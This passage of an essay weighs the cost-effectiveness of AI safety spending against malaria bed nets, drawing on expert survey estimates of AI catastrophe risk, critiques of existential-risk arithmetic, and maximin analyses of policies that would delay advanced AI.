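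The choice of class matters far more than any of this. If the class is only the 74 million Congolese people who would have had no nets, $1 billion of safety work has to lower *q* by a third of a percentage point, compared with 0.003 percentage points if the class is all eight billion people alive. If only people in extreme poverty count, the required reduction is about ten times as large as when everyone counts, because the class excludes nine out of ten of the people whom safety work protects.

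### Current estimates of AI risk

The break-even point looks harder to achieve if *q* is small, because safety work would have to remove a larger share of the risk. Lowering *q* by 0.030 percentage points means removing 0.3% of the risk if *q* is 10%, but 3% if *q* is 1%.

The largest recent survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

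These numbers are higher than those from the year before, when the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2% for the same question, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports from the 2023 survey. The rise in the median may partly reflect who replied. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the latest round responded, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

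Other groups asked about narrower events. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey in which an expert panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

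The last column of the table treats each estimate as *q* and uses the break-even point of 3.0 hundredths.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | 10% (median) | 0.3% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% | 1% |
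| Expert panel, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% (median) | 1.5% |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% (median) | 0.3% |

Most of these figures probably overstate *q*, the probability that AI kills everyone alive. People may survive losing control of their future, and most may survive a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A disaster in 2090 would also take few years of life from anyone alive today. For 2050, the panel's median estimates were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

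Some estimates are much higher. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Before a Harvard event about AI risk, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question the organisers had adapted from the AI Impacts survey. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

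The wording of questions explains only part of the disagreement among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they cannot. A funder who averages the two camps' estimates gets a number that few people in either camp would accept.

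### What a dollar of safety work buys

There is almost no direct evidence about how much spending on safety reduces *q*, and a donor could not work this out even from a precise estimate of *q*.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) distinguishes absolute from relative reductions in risk. An absolute reduction of one percentage point takes a 10% risk to 9%, while a relative reduction of 1% takes it to 9.9%. The break-even point is an absolute reduction, so anyone who claims that a project removes some share of the risk also has to say how large the risk is.

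In a model that Thorstad discusses, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assume that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% in relative terms. If AI safety spending were equally effective against a 10% risk, $1 billion would lower *q* by 0.0004 percentage points, about one seventy-fifth of the reduction needed to match bed nets. But this is weak evidence about AI safety, because the effect of the $250 billion is itself an assumption, and the first billion dollars in a young field might achieve far more than an average billion in a huge programme.

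The results of such models also depend heavily on what else the models include. Thorstad points out that people who survive a biological threat may still die in some other catastrophe. When he adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost of saving a year of life in the most favourable version of the model rises from $0.125–$5 to $50–$200. This objection matters less when only people now alive count, since most of them will not live to face the risks of later centuries. But it shows that a project can pass or fail a cost-effectiveness test by a wide margin before there is any evidence of what it achieves.

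Rethink Priorities' argument has a similar problem, because the paper does not include a price for its one basis point. Lowering *q* by that much would prevent about 81,000 deaths among people in extreme poverty on average. At $4,100 per death prevented, nets could prevent as many for about $330 million. On these assumptions, safety work is better for the class only if it can lower *q* by one basis point for less than that.

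GiveWell used a household survey from 2023–24 to check whether earlier net campaigns in the Congo had reduced malaria and child deaths, and found effects broadly in line with its predictions. AI safety researchers can test whether a method makes an AI system behave better, but they cannot observe whether it prevented extinction. To estimate the change in *q* from a test result, someone has to judge whether the method will work on more capable systems, whether companies will use it, and whether they would have found it anyway.

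Reasonable guesses therefore lead to opposite answers. If *q* is 10% and $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, *q* falls by 0.1 percentage points, more than three times the break-even point. If it removes only a thousandth, *q* falls by 0.01 percentage points, and nets are about three times as good. A donor who is confident of either answer is relying on an estimate that nobody has been able to test.

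### A policy that changes the risk by whole percentage points

Governments can do things that no donor can pay for directly. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate to halt the race to build superintelligence. If such an agreement worked, it might change *q* by several percentage points instead of hundredths of a percentage point.

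The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 that is four percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. For 2100, it is eight points higher. The experts commented that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. These differences give a rough idea of the scale, but they do not show what a treaty would achieve, because progress might also be slow for reasons unrelated to policy. If a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, preventing it would lower the average person's chance of death by only a tenth as much as preventing extinction would.

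If a policy lowers *q* by two percentage points, each poor person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe also falls by two points, which prevents about 16 million deaths on average among the 811 million people in extreme poverty. If everyone who died of malaria in 2024 had been extremely poor, ending malaria would have lowered the average annual risk of death for the extremely poor by about 0.075 percentage points. It would take about 27 years without malaria to match the policy.

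A policy that slows AI down may also delay a cure for malaria. GiveWell estimates that malaria kills 0.88% of children under five in the Congo each year. If advanced AI would quickly end malaria there, a delay of about two years and three months would add as much to a child's risk of death as the two-point fall in *q* would remove, assuming the child stayed under five throughout. Each child would soon grow out of the most dangerous years, but others would be born during the delay.

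This example assumes that a cure would reach the children who need it. A bed net costs about $6, yet without mass campaigns only around a quarter of children in the Congo would sleep under one.

Slower economic growth could do more harm. The World Bank's *Poverty* says that the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen by about 1.5 billion since 1990, largely because of broad growth in East and South Asia. Without stronger growth per person, the Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than now. Delaying AI would keep many people poor for longer if AI would bring that growth to poor countries, but the poor would lose less from a delay if most of the gains went to rich countries.

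*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. A planner who cares mainly about the poor needs to know how much of that growth would reach them. For a poor adult like Ben, who would lose 20 good years in a catastrophe, a two-percentage-point fall in *q* is worth 0.4 years, or nearly five months. If he lost one month of good life for each year of delay, the policy would be better for him as long as the delay was shorter than 4.8 years. If he lost six months for each year, even a one-year delay would be too long.

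### Why the rules agree more easily about policy

A donor who spends a grant on AI safety cannot also spend it on bed nets, but a government can usually regulate AI and still buy nets. Protecting Ada and Ben through regulation therefore doesn't usually require letting Cleo die of malaria.

Suppose the government buys Cleo's net in any case and is considering a policy that would delay advanced AI by three years. The delay gives people time to make AI safe, but it might only postpone the catastrophe by three years. It also holds back useful AI, so Ben and Cleo each lose one good year in the states where they survive.

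| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous, policy would work | AI is dangerous, policy would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | (80, 50, 40) | (40, 30, 6) | (40, 30, 6) |
| Three-year delay | (80, 49, 39) | (80, 49, 39) | (43, 33, 9) |

Under outcome maximin, the government adopts the policy. The worst total is 85 years with the delay and 76 without it, because even a failed policy gives everyone three more years. The possibility of failure cancelled the case for safety research, but it does not cancel the case for this policy unless the government also lists a state in which everyone dies tonight.

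Cleo has the lowest position in every cell, so person maximin depends on how the policy affects her. If AI is dangerous, she is better off with the delay whether or not the policy works, but she loses a year if AI is benign. When *q* is 10%, her expected position rises if the policy lowers *q* by more than two percentage points. Hardly any donor could expect to lower *q* that much alone, but a government or group of governments might.

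The agreement depends on the delay doing fairly little harm to the poor. If Cleo lost five good years instead of one, her expected position would be lower with the policy than without it, even if the policy removed the whole 10% risk, so the government would reject it under person maximin. Under outcome maximin the government would still adopt the policy, because she would lose those years only in states that are not the worst. The agreement also fails if the government pays for enforcement by cutting its budget for nets, since it then faces the donor's original choice.

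Donors can also try to influence policy. Ignoring the costs of delay, $10 million of research or campaigning for a policy that lowers *q* by two points matches nets for the extremely poor if it raises the chance of the policy by about one in 6,700. That increase is small, but it is all the donor can claim credit for. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert already gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Nobody can measure whether a particular campaign raised such a probability by one in 6,700 or lowered it.
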